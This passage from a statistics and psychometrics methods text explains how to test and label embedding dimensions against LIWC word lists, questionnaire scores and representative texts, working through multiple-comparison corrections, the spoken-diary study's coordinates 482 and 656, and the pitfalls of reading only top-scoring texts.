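A top correlation of 0.2 from a search of the whole table is no higher than pure noise would produce. With 12,285 independent texts, noise would produce a top correlation of only 0.04.

The tests aren't independent, because coordinates correlate with one another and categories share words. The expected number of false findings is still 3,840, but they tend to occur in groups. If coordinate 17 correlates with sadness words by chance, it will probably also correlate with negative emotion words, since that list includes the sadness words. A researcher could easily mistake such a group for a theme supported by several categories.

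There are several ways to correct for this:

- The *Bonferroni* correction divides .05 by the number of tests. With 76,800 tests and 500 texts, a correlation has to reach about 0.22.
- The *Benjamini–Hochberg* procedure is less strict. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and accepts the first k. This aims to keep false findings to 5 per cent of the accepted ones. Eichstaedt and colleagues used it when relating 2,000 topics and 11,894 words and phrases to age, gender and personality.
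- A *permutation test* shuffles which row of LIWC scores goes with which text, recalculates the whole table, and notes the largest correlation. After 1,000 shuffles, the researcher keeps only real correlations that exceed 95 per cent of those maxima. Shuffling whole rows preserves the overlap between categories, which makes this the most suitable option for a single search through the table. Data with repeated texts call for averaging within people first.

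The count has to include every correlation the researcher looked at, not just those for the coordinates reported in the paper. A simpler safeguard is to search for correlations in one half of the texts and test only the few best categories in the other half.

### How much of the dimension the lists explain

A correlation can survive all these corrections and still be too small to support a label. If a coordinate correlates at 0.30 with first-person pronouns, the pronouns account for 9 per cent of its variation. It's therefore worth fitting a regression that predicts the coordinate from all the categories together, and then checking the predictions on held-out texts:

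R² = 1 − Σ(d − d̂)² / Σ(d − d̄)²

Here d is a text's score on the dimension, d̂ is the predicted score and d̄ is the average score. Calculating R² on held-out texts is essential because the regression can fit noise. With 500 texts and 99 categories of pure noise, it would appear to explain about 99/499, or 20 per cent, of the variation in the texts used to fit it. It would explain none of the variation in new texts, where R² would usually be negative.

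If the held-out figure is 15 per cent, no weighted sum of the categories captures the other 85 per cent of the coordinate's variation, and a label taken from the strongest correlations describes a small part of the coordinate. That might be acceptable for a modest association claim, but it would be a poor basis for using the coordinate as a scale.

### Coordinates 482 and 656

The spoken-diary study that identified coordinate 482 is a good test of the procedure because it's large and its analysis is clear. Koch and colleagues asked psychology students at the University of Texas to record themselves up to three times a day for three weeks in 2018. Just before each recording, the students rated how content, sad and energetic they felt. After dropping very short recordings and those with several speakers, the researchers had 12,285 recordings from 934 people. They scored the transcripts on 99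 categories of LIWC-22, the latest version.

They then predicted the ratings with an *elastic net*, which combines the lasso and ridge penalties described earlier, here in equal parts. All recordings from one person stayed together in either the training or the test data, so the model always had to predict the feelings of people it hadn't seen. The correlations between predicted and reported feelings were as follows:

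| Input | Contentment | Sadness | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings (1,024 coordinates) | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| LIWC (99 categories) | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Speech embeddings from the audio (1,024 coordinates) | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Pitch, loudness and similar features (88) | 0.15 | undefined | 0.11 |
| Everything combined | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.35 |

One value was undefined because the model made almost the same prediction for everyone. LIWC did almost as well as the text embeddings. For contentment, the middle 95 per cent of test results ran from 0.28 to 0.40 for the embeddings and from 0.25 to 0.38 for LIWC. Anyone who only wanted to predict contentment from such transcripts could use LIWC's 99 named categories and have much less to interpret.

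To interpret the embeddings, Koch and colleagues took the coordinates with the largest positive and largest negative average weights for each feeling. For contentment, these were coordinate 482, with a weight of 0.34, and coordinate 656, with a weight of −0.36. Both weights kept their sign across the middle 95 per cent of 50 refits, which is reassuring because penalised regression can select coordinates arbitrarily. However, the refits shared most of their data, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the result is stable.

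Transcripts that scored high on coordinate 482 had fewer personal pronouns, negations and words for thinking and reasoning. Those that scored high on coordinate 656 had more of all three. The researchers interpret this second pattern as a more self-focused way of talking about one's situation, and they cite earlier work that links "I" and "me" to negative feelings.

Their figure displays only five LIWC categories for each feeling. The rule for choosing them was to take the five with the largest value of

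|ρ(positive coordinate, category) − ρ(negative coordinate, category)|

Choosing categories by the difference between their correlations with two coordinates is a sensible way to find out how the coordinates differ, but the result is easy to misread as a description of each one. In an invented example, first-person pronouns correlate at −0.20 with coordinate 482 and at 0.20 with coordinate 656. The difference is 0.40, so the category would probably appear. Words about work correlate at 0.45 with 482 and at 0.40 with 656. The difference is only 0.05, so the category would not appear, even though it describes both coordinates best. The rule also favours categories whose correlations have opposite signs, so the mirror-image profiles are partly a product of the selection and shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

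Chance correlations are a smaller problem here. Six coordinates and 99 categories give 594 correlations, and if all recordings were independent, the largest one expected by chance would be about 0.03. Even if all of a person's recordings together carried only as much information as one, it would be about 0.10.

"Self-focus" is one of several labels that fit the profile of coordinate 656, and the word counts can't show which is right. The students had to describe their situation as well as their thoughts and feelings. Someone who says "Sitting in the library, about to get lunch with friends" uses few pronouns, negations and words for reasoning. Coordinate 482 could therefore track how much a student describes a scene, and 656 how much they reflect on it.

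A coordinate's weight describes its contribution after the model accounts for the other 1,023, while its LIWC profile describes the whole coordinate, including any part unrelated to contentment. The size of the weight also depends on how widely the coordinate varies. In the LIWC-only model, the strongest predictor of contentment was positive emotion words, not pronouns. For sadness and energy, however, the most predictive coordinates aligned with emotion words and emotional tone, which also predicted those feelings in the LIWC models.

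Koch and colleagues also tested how much the predictions depended on people naming their feelings. They replaced 68 emotion terms, such as "happy" and "angry", with a neutral placeholder and repeated the analysis. The correlations fell by 0.05 to 0.07 for LIWC and by 0.02 to 0.04 for the text embeddings. The embeddings evidently draw on context that LIWC misses. However, the placeholder still shows that the speaker named some emotion, and many other words that hint at emotion, such as "crying", may have remained.

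This masking test compared whole prediction models, so it provides no evidence about coordinate 482. But one can test a coordinate's label in the same way, by masking the words behind the correlation, embedding the texts again, and checking whether they keep roughly the same order on the coordinate. If masking "I" and "me" scrambled the order, the coordinate would depend on the pronouns themselves, whereas if the order stayed roughly the same, it would depend on something that usually accompanies them.

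### How accurate the word lists are

All of this assumes that the sadness category measures sadness, and an older test suggests how wrong such an assumption can be. *Identification of Emotional Expression With Cancer Survivors* (McDonnell, Owen and Bantum, 2020) compared three versions of LIWC with trained coders on 165,754 words that 63 women with breast cancer had written in an online support group. The coders marked about 18 of every 1,000 words as expressing emotion, while LIWC 2015 marked 61. Those 61 included about 16 of the coders' 18, so about 45 were false positives.

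The proportion of correct hits was 38 per cent for sadness, 50 per cent for anxiety and 21 per cent for positive emotion. The larger dictionaries of 2007 and 2015 found more of the emotion words than the 2001 version but also produced more false alarms. The coding rules may make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because coders seem to have marked only the most emotional word in a sentence, so "scared and worried" might have counted as one hit and one false alarm. LIWC-22 has since replaced all three versions, so these figures don't directly apply to it.

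False alarms distort a correlation when they vary with the dimension. If LIWC overcounted emotion threefold in every text, the texts would keep their order and ρ wouldn't change. But before 2015, LIWC counted every "like" as a positive emotion word, including the "like" in "it was, like, ten o'clock". A coordinate that tracked casual speech would have correlated with LIWC's positive emotion score, and a researcher might have called it "cheerfulness".

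Random errors in word-list scores make real relationships look weaker. If a coordinate correlates at 0.60 with true sadness and the sadness list correlates at 0.50 with true sadness, the expected correlation between the coordinate and the list is 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30, provided their errors are unrelated. If a list measures sadness poorly, its low correlation with a coordinate is therefore weak evidence against labeling that coordinate "sadness".

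The newest comparison sets LIWC against ratings by a language model. Jeong, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Derived Outputs as Psychological Measures*, collected voice diaries from 279 Korean call-centre workers over 15 days. GPT-5.2 rated each of 3,556 days of diaries on 13 properties, and the researchers compared its ratings with the nearest LIWC-22 categories. Some of the results:

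| Property | Correlation between LIWC and GPT-5.2 | Days LIWC scored zero | Days GPT-5.2 scored zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social references | 0.79 | 15% | 22% |
| Work | 0.72 | 14% | 10% |
| Anger | 0.65 | 78% | 41% |
| Sadness | 0.48 | 86% | 44% |
| Negative emotion | 0.38 | 5% | 1% |
| Self-focus | 0.28 | 0% | 0% |
| Anxiety | 0.08 | 19% | 8% |

The agreement is good for topics that people mention by name, but there is almost none for anxiety. The GPT-5.2 ratings predicted the workers' own stress ratings much better than LIWC did. Personal characteristics and diary length explained 13.2 per cent of the variation in daily stress. This rose to 16.9 per cent with LIWC added, 30.4 per cent with the GPT-5.2 ratings added instead, and 31.3 per cent with both.

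Three clinicians who didn't know which method had produced each profile preferred the GPT-5.2 profile in 261 of 312 judgements (84 per cent). But Jeong and colleagues had chosen the diaries on which the two methods disagreed most, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary diaries.

The comparison also puts LIWC at a disadvantage. It has no current Korean dictionary, so it scored an English machine translation, while GPT-5.2 rated the original. Korean speakers often leave out "I", and the translator has to put it back, which probably explains part of the low figure for self-focus. Even so, the figure of 0.28 is a reason for caution about calling coordinate 656 "self-focus" because of its pronouns, since a percentage of pronouns and a judgement of self-focus can measure rather different things.

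### Where the counts go wrong

Ambiguous words cause more errors in word counting than negation, its best-known weakness. In an earlier study that Eichstaedt and colleagues describe, raters checked 100 Facebook posts that contained emotion words from LIWC 2007. About half of the false hits came from words with more than one sense or part of speech. "Sick", for example, counts as negative emotion in that version, although many young people use it as praise. Negation caused 21 per cent of the false hits, as when LIWC counts a sadness word in "I'm not sad".

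A common word can dominate a category even when it is used in a sense the list didn't intend. In the Facebook sample, 96 words made up over half of all word use, and use is similarly uneven within each list. In LIWC 2007, one of the most frequent words in the category for friends was "honey". Eichstaedt and colleagues found several such cases in that version and none in LIWC 2015, but they still recommend checking which words produce a result. For a dimension, this means listing the five or ten most frequent matches in the study's own texts, reading a few of them in context, and recalculating the correlation without them. If the correlation with the friends category disappears when "honey" is removed, the dimension should not be labeled "friends".

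A short text often scores zero on a category because it has too few words to include any from that category. Sadness was zero on 86 per cent of days in the Korean diaries, which averaged 98 words a day. When 86 per cent of texts tie at zero, ρ can't exceed √(1 − 0.86³), or about 0.60, even for a coordinate that orders the texts perfectly by sadness. The diary entries behind coordinate 482 were shorter still. If the label is supposed to describe people rather than moments, several texts from the same person can be combined. Another option is to analyse whether a sadness word occurs at all, and to report the result as such.

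Dictionaries also cover some languages much better than others. In *Disentangling the Interpretive and Predictive Roles of LIWC*, Yeh, Chandra and colleagues (2026) applied LIWC to two English and three Chinese collections of speech from people with and without depression. The English dictionary covered about 96 per cent of the words, and the Chinese one covered between 72 and 83 per cent. The Chinese version also has fewer categories, and its counts depend on how the software divides a sentence into words. If a dimension's correlation with a LIWC score is 0.3 in English texts and 0.2 in Chinese ones, the difference might therefore come from the dictionaries rather than the dimension.

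Even with good coverage, a category can mean different things in different settings. In one of the English interview collections, people with depression used more first-person singular pronouns than others, by 0.36 standard deviations. In recordings of Chinese psychiatric consultations, the difference was 0.02, presumably because patients answering a psychiatrist's questions all talk about themselves. A label such as "depressive self-focus" that fits the interviews may therefore not fit the consultations.

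### Whether word lists add anything to embeddings

Although LIWC is crude, it has some predictive value. In the Facebook data, LIWC 2015 predicted personality traits with an average correlation of 0.28, compared with 0.37 to 0.39 for topic models and embeddings. But a set of features can improve a prediction even if its named categories aren't the reason, so Yeh and colleagues designed a stricter test.

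They first trained classifiers to detect depression from embeddings, and then added one of four versions of the LIWC scores:

- the real scores
- the real scores after a principal component rotation, which keeps nearly all the information but removes the named axes
- a real set of scores that belonged to a different person
- random values with the same spread as the real ones

If the named categories carry information about the person, the person's real scores should give better results than a stranger's, but they hardly did. The researchers ran the main test with two sets of embeddings and measured success by macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms in both groups. Adding the real scores changed macro-F1 by 0.002 with one set and by −0.008 with the other. Compared with a stranger's scores, the real scores gave a macro-F1 that was 0.008 higher with one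 set and 0.001 lower with the other. When the researchers put ordinary sentence embeddings through the same procedure, the real embeddings gave a macro-F1 0.082 higher than a stranger's.

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction, and none could have been, because the smallest possible p-value with only five collections was .0625. The collections were also small, with 52 to 275 people each. So this is weak evidence that LIWC adds nothing. Even if it does add nothing, LIWC could still be useful for labelling. If the embeddings already contained everything LIWC counts, adding it would not improve them, but it would be well suited to describing them.

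Yeh and colleagues checked this possibility by predicting each LIWC category from the embeddings in held-out people. The average R² was negative in all five collections, which is worse than guessing the category's mean every time. Their setup may explain this, since they had over a thousand inputs, few people, and a penalty they didn't tune. Even so, in one English collection, a third of the categories had an R² above 0.10 with one set of embeddings. A proper answer would need thousands of texts, which a collection the size of the spoken diaries would provide.

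### Scoring texts by similarity to a word list

Instead of counting words, one can use an embedding model to measure how close a text is to a category. *SENTECON* (Lin and Morency, 2023) embeds every word on a LIWC list, averages the embeddings into a *centroid*, and scores a text by its cosine similarity to that centroid. A variant replaces the words with sentences that contain them, taken from the same kind of text as the one being studied.

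Suppose a sadness list contains only "lonely" and "crying", with invented embeddings of (0.9, 0.3, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.1, 0.7). Their centroid is (0.8, 0.2, 0.5). "I miss my sister and I can't sleep" has a cosine of 0.97 with the centroid, and the text about the train has a cosine of −0.48. Counting listed words would give both texts a score of zero, because neither contains any.

To test the method, Lin and Morency had six people rate each of 100 lines from the sitcom *Friends* on 52 LIWC categories. The similarity scores agreed with the ratings significantly better than word counts did. For ten randomly chosen lines listed in the paper, the average correlation with the ratings was 0.31 for similarity and 0.19 for counting. The method also handled word senses better. When "hard" meant "difficult", its scores were closer to those of words for difficulty than to those of words for force, and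 the reverse held for the other sense.

Measuring how close a text's embedding is to a word list doesn't solve negation, since a sentence like "I'm not sad" still lies close to the sadness words. Training the embedding model further can also change what a category's score measures, even though its label stays the same. After Lin and Morency trained the model further on a prediction task, accuracy on film reviews rose from 86.5 to 93.4 per cent, but on the sitcom lines a model trained further in the same way agreed with the raters less well than plain word counting did.

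For interpreting a dimension there is a more basic objection, which doesn't apply to counting. If the embeddings have length 1, the similarity score in the example equals

(0.8 × coordinate 1 + 0.2 × coordinate 2 + 0.5 × coordinate 3) / 0.96

The similarity scores for the sadness list measure texts along a direction in the same embedding space, and coordinate 1 has the largest weight in that direction. The scores and the coordinate will tend to correlate whether or not either has much to do with sadness, so a researcher who takes the correlation as support for the label is partly comparing the coordinate with itself. Calculating the scores with a different embedding model reduces the problem, although two models that learned from similar text may share some of their mistakes. Repeating the analysis with random lists of equally common words also helps. If a random list correlates with coordinate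 1 almost as strongly as the sadness list does, the correlation is weak evidence that the coordinate represents sadness.

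## Comparing dimensions with scores on known traits and topics

Word counts and word-list similarities come from the texts, but a *domain score* can come from elsewhere, such as a questionnaire the writer filled in. A correlation with such a score can't arise just because a word happens to be on a list. Researchers correlate domain scores with a dimension the same way they correlate LIWC percentages. Choosing the scores and interpreting several correlations together is harder, because a dimension that correlates with anxiety usually correlates with a few other things.

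### Where the scores come from

Questionnaires that the writers completed are the most independent source of scores. *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection* (Luongo, Marocco and Milano, 2026) used 247 observations from 145 people, who answered questions such as whether they had been depressed over the last two weeks and completed standard scales for depression, anxiety and worry. Text scores correlated with the scales at up to 0.87 for depression and 0.75 for worry, after an adjustment for measurement error in the scales. These figures come from short answers, such as a few chosen words or phrases, and whole paragraphs gave lower correlations. Someone who has just been asked about depression will usually say how depressed they are, so diary entries would probably give much lower correlations. The scales also cover the past week or longer, so a dimension that tracks mood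 changes within a day might hardly correlate with them.

Existing annotations describe the text rather than the writer. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* fitted a direction to each of 27 emotions, using 58,009 Reddit comments that raters had annotated for those emotions. The correlations ranged from 0.12 for relief to 0.45 for gratitude. The raters saw only the comments, so their annotations can show whether a dimension tracks expressed emotion, but not whether the writer felt it. The topic and sentiment labels that Iacus and Qi compared with their binary codes have the same limitation.

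Group or genre membership is the easiest score to get. For example, a researcher can code posts from a depression forum as 1 and posts from a cooking forum as 0, then correlate these codes with the dimension. But the forums differ in topic, length and style as well as mood, so a high correlation is consistent with many labels for the dimension. Membership is more useful for ruling labels out. If a dimension labeled "sadness" separates the forums but is unrelated to mood within either of them, it probably tracks which forum a post came from rather than sadness.

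*Word norms* are average human ratings of single words. The best-known English set contains ratings of 13,915 words for valence (pleasantness), arousal (from calm to excited) and dominance (feeling in control). Directions fitted to these ratings correlated with them at 0.73 for valence, 0.58 for arousal and 0.67 for dominance. Norms suit embeddings that give each word one fixed list of numbers. A transformer can also embed a single word, but one-word texts are unusual, and a dimension that tracks a property in single words may not track it in diary entries.

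### Directions built from opposed words

When no scores exist, a researcher can build a direction from *seed words*, which are words chosen for the two ends of a scale. The method averages the embeddings at each end and subtracts one average from the other. *Semantic projection* then measures how far a text x lies along the resulting direction a:

a = (average of one end) − (average of the other end)

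score(x) = (x · a) / |a|

In the earlier example, the sadness words "lonely" and "crying" had an average embedding of (0.8, 0.2, 0.5). If "cheerful" and "laughing" average (−0.2, 0.2, −0.5), the difference is (1, 0, 1), and the four example texts score 0.71, 0.95, −0.71 and −0.95. Coordinate 2 doesn't affect these scores because both averages have the same value on it. The main advantage over a single word list is that subtraction removes what the two lists share, such as being words for emotions.

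Directions built from seed words don't always match human ratings. Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, measured how often such directions put two items in the same order as human raters did. The directions scored 87 per cent for the gender of first names but 46 per cent for the speed of sports, where guessing would score about 50 per cent. A direction for animal size overestimated "mammoth", perhaps because the word is also an adjective meaning "huge". It's therefore worth checking a seed-word direction against some human ratings before comparing a dimension with it, and repeating the comparison with different seeds.

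Even a good seed-word direction is weak evidence for a dimension's label because, like the similarity scores for a word list, it comes from the same embedding space as the dimension.

### Reading a table of correlations

The following invented table compares three dimensions with the questionnaire scores of 300 people:

| | Anxiety | Sadness | Sociability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension A | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
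| Dimension B | 0.10 | 0.38 | −0.22 |
| Dimension C | −0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 |

Anxiety has the highest number in dimension A's row, but that isn't enough to justify labeling the dimension "anxiety". The 0.45 correlation with anxiety is convergent evidence for that label, but the 0.43 correlation with sadness is discriminant evidence against it. The gap of 0.02 is also far too small to favor one label over the other. If anxiety and sadness correlate at 0.60, a gap of this size would need a sample of about 5,900 people to be statistically significant.

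"Distress" fits dimension A better, and the table allows a simple check of it. The correlation between the dimension and the sum of the standardised anxiety and sadness scores is

(0.45 + 0.43) / √(2 + 2 × 0.60) = 0.49

which is higher than the correlation with either score alone. The 0.05 for sociability suggests that the dimension isn't just picking up anything a questionnaire might measure. But the table has no column for anger. If anger also correlated at 0.44, "negative emotion" would be a better label than "distress", so the choice of columns limits which labels a researcher can reject.

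Reading down the columns also helps. Dimension A has the highest correlation with sadness, but dimension B is more specific to sadness, so a researcher looking for a sadness dimension should probably prefer B.

Small differences between correlations can also come from the questionnaires, since measurement error weakens their correlations as it does those of word lists. The usual correction, which Luongo and colleagues also applied, divides the correlation by the square root of the score's reliability. If the anxiety scale had a reliability of 0.9 and the sadness scale 0.6, the corrected correlations for dimension A would be 0.47 for anxiety and 0.56 for sadness, so sadness would have the stronger correlation.

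A score may not measure the trait it is named after. Jeong and colleagues found almost no agreement between the daily anxiety scores from LIWC and GPT-5.2. If day-to-day noise were the problem, averaging each worker's diaries over 15 days should have raised the correlation. Averaging raised it from 0.48 to 0.60 for sadness, but for anxiety it remained near zero, at −0.02. A dimension could therefore match one of these anxiety scores well and be unrelated to the other.

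### How closely embeddings match human scores

These comparisons are useful only if the way embeddings are organised is meaningfully related to human traits. Several studies have tested this by embedding questionnaire items or single words and comparing the embeddings with people's answers.

Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, embedded the 57 items of a questionnaire that measures 19 values, such as hedonism and security. For each of the 171 pairs of values, they compared the similarity of the embeddings with the correlation in people's answers from 49 countries. The two measures correlated at 0.74, so the embeddings accounted for 55 per cent of the variation in the correlations from people's answers.

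To get this result, they first subtracted the average item embedding from every item's embedding. Without this step, nearly all questionnaire items have similar embeddings, even though some values oppose each other. People who value conformity, for example, tend to value independence less. The subtraction makes the embeddings add up to zero, which guarantees that some similarities will be negative, so the evidence is that the right pairs tended to become negative.

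Yanitski and Westbury (2026), in *semanticfa*, ran a similar comparison on a 50-item personality inventory, with answers from 874,434 people. They used *factor analysis*, which looks for a few underlying factors that explain why some items go together. They applied it once to the similarities between item embeddings and once to the correlations between people's answers. Each factor has a list of *loadings*, which give the strength of its relation to each item, and the table shows the cosine between the two lists for every pair of factors:

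| Factor from embeddings | Human Openness | Human Conscientiousness | Human Extraversion | Human Agreeableness | Human Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.92 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Extraversion | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Agreeableness | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.52 | −0.01 |
| Neuroticism | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

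The table shows convergent and discriminant evidence. Openness is the clearest case, with one high value and four low ones. The semantic Extraversion and Agreeableness factors both match human Agreeableness at 0.52. The semantic Extraversion factor contains items such as "I feel comfortable around people" and "I make people feel at ease", so "warmth and sociability" would be a more accurate label for it.

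All ten items in the semantic Agreeableness factor describe the lack of something, including "I don't talk a lot" and "I am not interested in abstract ideas". The embeddings seem to have grouped them partly by their negative phrasing. Someone who relied on the highest number in the row would have missed this.

Across all pairs of single items, similarity in meaning correlated with similarity in people's answers at only 0.46. One reason is that embeddings handle opposites badly. Items from the same trait with opposite meanings averaged a similarity of 0.58, about the same as items from different traits (0.57), although people answered them in opposite ways. A dimension that correlates with extraversion items may therefore reflect talk about parties and company, whether or not the writer enjoys them.

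Studies of single words give similar results. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, used the vectors that a language model assigns to tokens before any processing. They built 28 directions from opposites such as "kind" and "cruel", and compared the positions of 301 words along them with ratings from a survey of 1,750 Americans. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, repeated the test with 32 directions in the middle layers of language models and found correlations from just above 0.3 to above 0.8. Embeddings evidently contain a lot of information about human judgements, but the correlations vary so much between scales that the average is a poor guide to whether a particular direction can be trusted.

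### Why related properties share a direction

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues found that people's ratings of words on dozens of scales mostly reduce to three: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. The scales overlap because, for example, people tend to rate soft things as kind. Kozlowski and colleagues found the same overlap in embeddings. Across pairs of scales, the cosine between the two embedding directions correlated at 0.76 with the correlation between the two scales in the survey.

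This probably happens because models learn from the contexts in which words appear. "Terrified" and "heartbroken" both often appear near words about crying, bad news and sleepless nights, so a model gives them partly similar numbers. The direction from calm to terrified therefore overlaps with the direction from happy to heartbroken. This overlap seems to be part of what the words mean to people, because when Kozlowski and colleagues removed the shared variation from the embeddings, the average correlation with human ratings fell by about 20 per cent.

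The overlap can also affect a model's output. Kozlowski and Boutyline moved the representations of words along one direction inside a language model, then had the model rate those words on other scales. The ratings shifted more on scales whose directions had a higher cosine similarity with the first direction.

Fitting a direction to a score can add overlap of its own. Suppose a model does have separate directions for anxiety and sadness, at right angles to each other, but the two properties correlate at 0.60 in the texts. The first direction of partial least squares, Xᵀy, is then proportional to

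anxiety direction + 0.60 × sadness direction

when y is anxiety, and the reverse when y is sadness. The cosine between the two fitted directions is (0.60 + 0.60) / (1 + 0.60²), or 0.88. A researcher might conclude that the model can't tell anxiety from sadness, when the overlap actually came from the texts and the method. Texts in which the two properties come apart would help to separate them.

Valence and dominance are an extreme case of overlap. When *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* placed the 27 emotions along both directions, their positions correlated at 0.96. It would be a mistake to call one direction "dominance" on this evidence, because it orders the emotions almost the same way as pleasantness does. The study then predicted each emotion's dominance from its valence and subtracted the prediction from the actual value. Anger had a dominance of −0.35 and a prediction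 of −0.41, which leaves 0.06. Fear had −0.04 left over, which fits with angry people tending to feel more in control than frightened people. But the remainders for all 27 emotions ranged only from −0.14 to 0.16, so the evidence for a separate dominance direction is weak.

Some properties occur together in people but are not described in similar language. Yanitski and Westbury describe a study of 145 psychiatric symptoms in which insomnia and physical complaints formed one factor in patients' answers but not in the wording of the items. An embedding dimension could therefore fail to reflect a connection that appears in questionnaire answers.

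### Questionnaire items in the training text

Many questionnaires are online, along with lists of which trait each item measures. A model trained on these lists might place items for the same trait close together because they were listed together, which would make the match with human answers look better than it should.

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 language models on four well-known questionnaires. The models matched items to the right trait almost perfectly, scoring 0.94 out of 1 on average. That isn't strong evidence of memorisation, since anyone who knows what extraversion means could classify "I am talkative". In a better test, which hid the most important word in each item, the models recovered the word 39 per cent of the time. GPT-5 recovered it 79 per cent of the time, which is hard to explain without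 some memory of the items. These models generate text, and embedding models may not remember as much. However, developers often build embedding models, including the Qwen3 model that Yanitski and Westbury used, from generative ones.

Yanitski and Westbury point out that a model that had simply memorised the published traits would not have mixed up Extraversion and Agreeableness. They can't rule out that the model partly memorised the three traits that came out well, and suggest rewording the items and embedding them again. Pellert and colleagues acknowledge that their questionnaire may also have been in the training text, but think this matters less because they never told the models what they were looking for. That isn't very reassuring, since a model could have learned which items belong together without being told.

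This problem mostly affects comparisons that embed the questionnaire itself. When a researcher correlates a dimension of diary embeddings with the diarists' own anxiety scores, the model may have been trained on every item on the scale, but it was not trained on these people's answers.

### Naming a dimension after the score that selected it

Suppose a researcher searches 1,024 coordinates for the one that best predicts anxiety among 300 people, finds a correlation of 0.25, and names the coordinate "anxiety". This is circular because the researcher chose the coordinate for its correlation with anxiety. A search of this size would typically find a correlation of about 0.20 in pure noise.

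Fitting a whole direction is even more flexible. Erk and Apidianaki fitted directions to human ratings of objects, with about 50 objects in most categories and 300 coordinates per word. The fit was perfect every time, even after they shuffled the ratings, because with more coordinates than ratings, some direction nearly always reproduces the ratings exactly. For words left out of the fitting, directions fitted to the original ratings ordered only 54 per cent of pairs correctly. Combining the ratings with seed words raised this to 80 per cent.

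Scores from held-out people solve this part of the problem, as held-out texts do for word lists. It is even better to give the held-out people a different anxiety questionnaire, which shows that the result doesn't depend on the wording of one scale. In a similar test for anxiety and worry, Luongo and colleagues built directions from the items of two anxiety questionnaires and compared the text scores with scores on two others. For depression, they took items for a direction from one scale and also compared text scores with that scale, so that comparison is less independent than the one with a separate depression scale.

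But a correlation that holds up in new people still doesn't justify naming the dimension after the trait. The same dimension might also be the one that correlates most strongly with sadness, anger or loneliness, and a search for any of those would have given it a different name. *Machine learning of language use on Twitter reveals weak and non-specific predictions* (2022) shows how easily this happens, although it used LIWC categories instead of embeddings. Its models for depression selected first-person singular pronouns in 66 per cent of runs, but its models for generalised anxiety selected them in 100 per cent and those for eating disorders in 99.9 per cent, so the result isn't good evidence that self-focus is linked to depression in particular. The best model explained only 4.5 per cent of the variation in scores on its questionnaire.

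A dimension that predicts a trait may also be about something other than that trait. *Psychometric Evaluation of Large Language Model Embeddings for Personality Trait Prediction* (2025) correlated the top principal components for each personality trait with LIWC categories. For neuroticism, the strongest correlation was 0.63, with words about politics. Perhaps the more neurotic writers in that sample wrote more about politics, but "neuroticism" would be a poor name for such a component.

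Scores from unrelated domains are the best protection against this. Besides anxiety, the researcher might include sadness and anger, to test whether the label is too narrow, and text length, age and interest in politics, which have no obvious place in the definition of anxiety. Suppose the selected coordinate correlates in new people at 0.24 with anxiety, 0.22 with sadness and 0.31 with text length. The correlation with anxiety has replicated, but the coordinate may mainly track how much people write. The researcher would next check whether the correlation remains among texts of similar length.

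## Reading representative texts

Correlations can only identify properties that somebody has already measured. If nobody scored the diary entries for night-time, correlations cannot show that a dimension tracks it. Reading some of the texts can show this without a codebook or questionnaire. But reading is easy to do badly, because people find a theme in most sets of ten texts that score high on the same dimension, even when the dimension is random.

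### A dimension that tracked the words on the screen

A memory experiment shows that even a quick look at the language can be informative. Ostrovsky, Ungermann and Donkin (2025), in *Using machine learning to automate the collection, transcription, and analysis*, describe software that records people thinking aloud, transcribes the recordings and embeds the transcripts. They tried it on 31 people, who studied lists of 32 words, then picked the studied word from pairs of words and rated their confidence. The researchers reduced the 384-number embeddings to a two-dimensional map with *t-SNE*, which tries to keep similar texts close together, to see whether the map would reflect a psychological concept such as confidence.

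They then looked at the most frequent words in each quarter of the map. One quarter contained many body parts and another many cities and countries. Half the words on each study list came from one of those categories, and participants often read the words aloud, so the map had mostly reproduced the experimenters' word lists. Words about certainty were about equally common in all three quarters that contained speech.

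The transcripts still contained some information about confidence. A separate classifier that read them agreed with the researchers 82 per cent of the time on whether the speaker sounded certain or uncertain, but only 36 per cent of the time on which of eight levels to choose. Someone who wanted a confidence dimension could replace the study words with a neutral placeholder before embedding the transcripts, or compare only transcripts that mention the same words. They should also avoid naming the axes of a t-SNE map, because the method preserves neighbourhoods but gives left and right no fixed meaning.

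### Why the top texts mislead

Researchers usually read the ten or so texts with the highest scores. This is reasonable for a feature that is zero for almost every text, but a coordinate or a fitted direction gives every text a score. Ten texts would be less than 0.1 per cent of the 12,285 spoken diary entries.

Reading only the texts that score highest on a dimension makes weak relationships look strong. Suppose a dimension correlates at 0.30 with sadness, so that sadness accounts for 9 per cent of its variation, and both follow a bell curve. Among texts that score three standard deviations above the mean on the dimension, 83 per cent are sadder than average, and a reader would probably call the dimension "sadness". Among texts half a standard deviation above the mean, 56 per cent are sadder than average, and a reader would hardly notice a pattern.

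A small group of unusual texts can also fill the top of the range. Suppose 50 of 10,000 diary entries are song lyrics, which score 3.5 standard deviations higher on average than the rest. The ten highest-scoring texts will almost always be lyrics, but the difference between lyrics and other entries accounts for only about 6 per cent of the dimension's variation. The label "song lyrics" would describe the top ten correctly but would not explain how the other 9,950 entries differ from one another.

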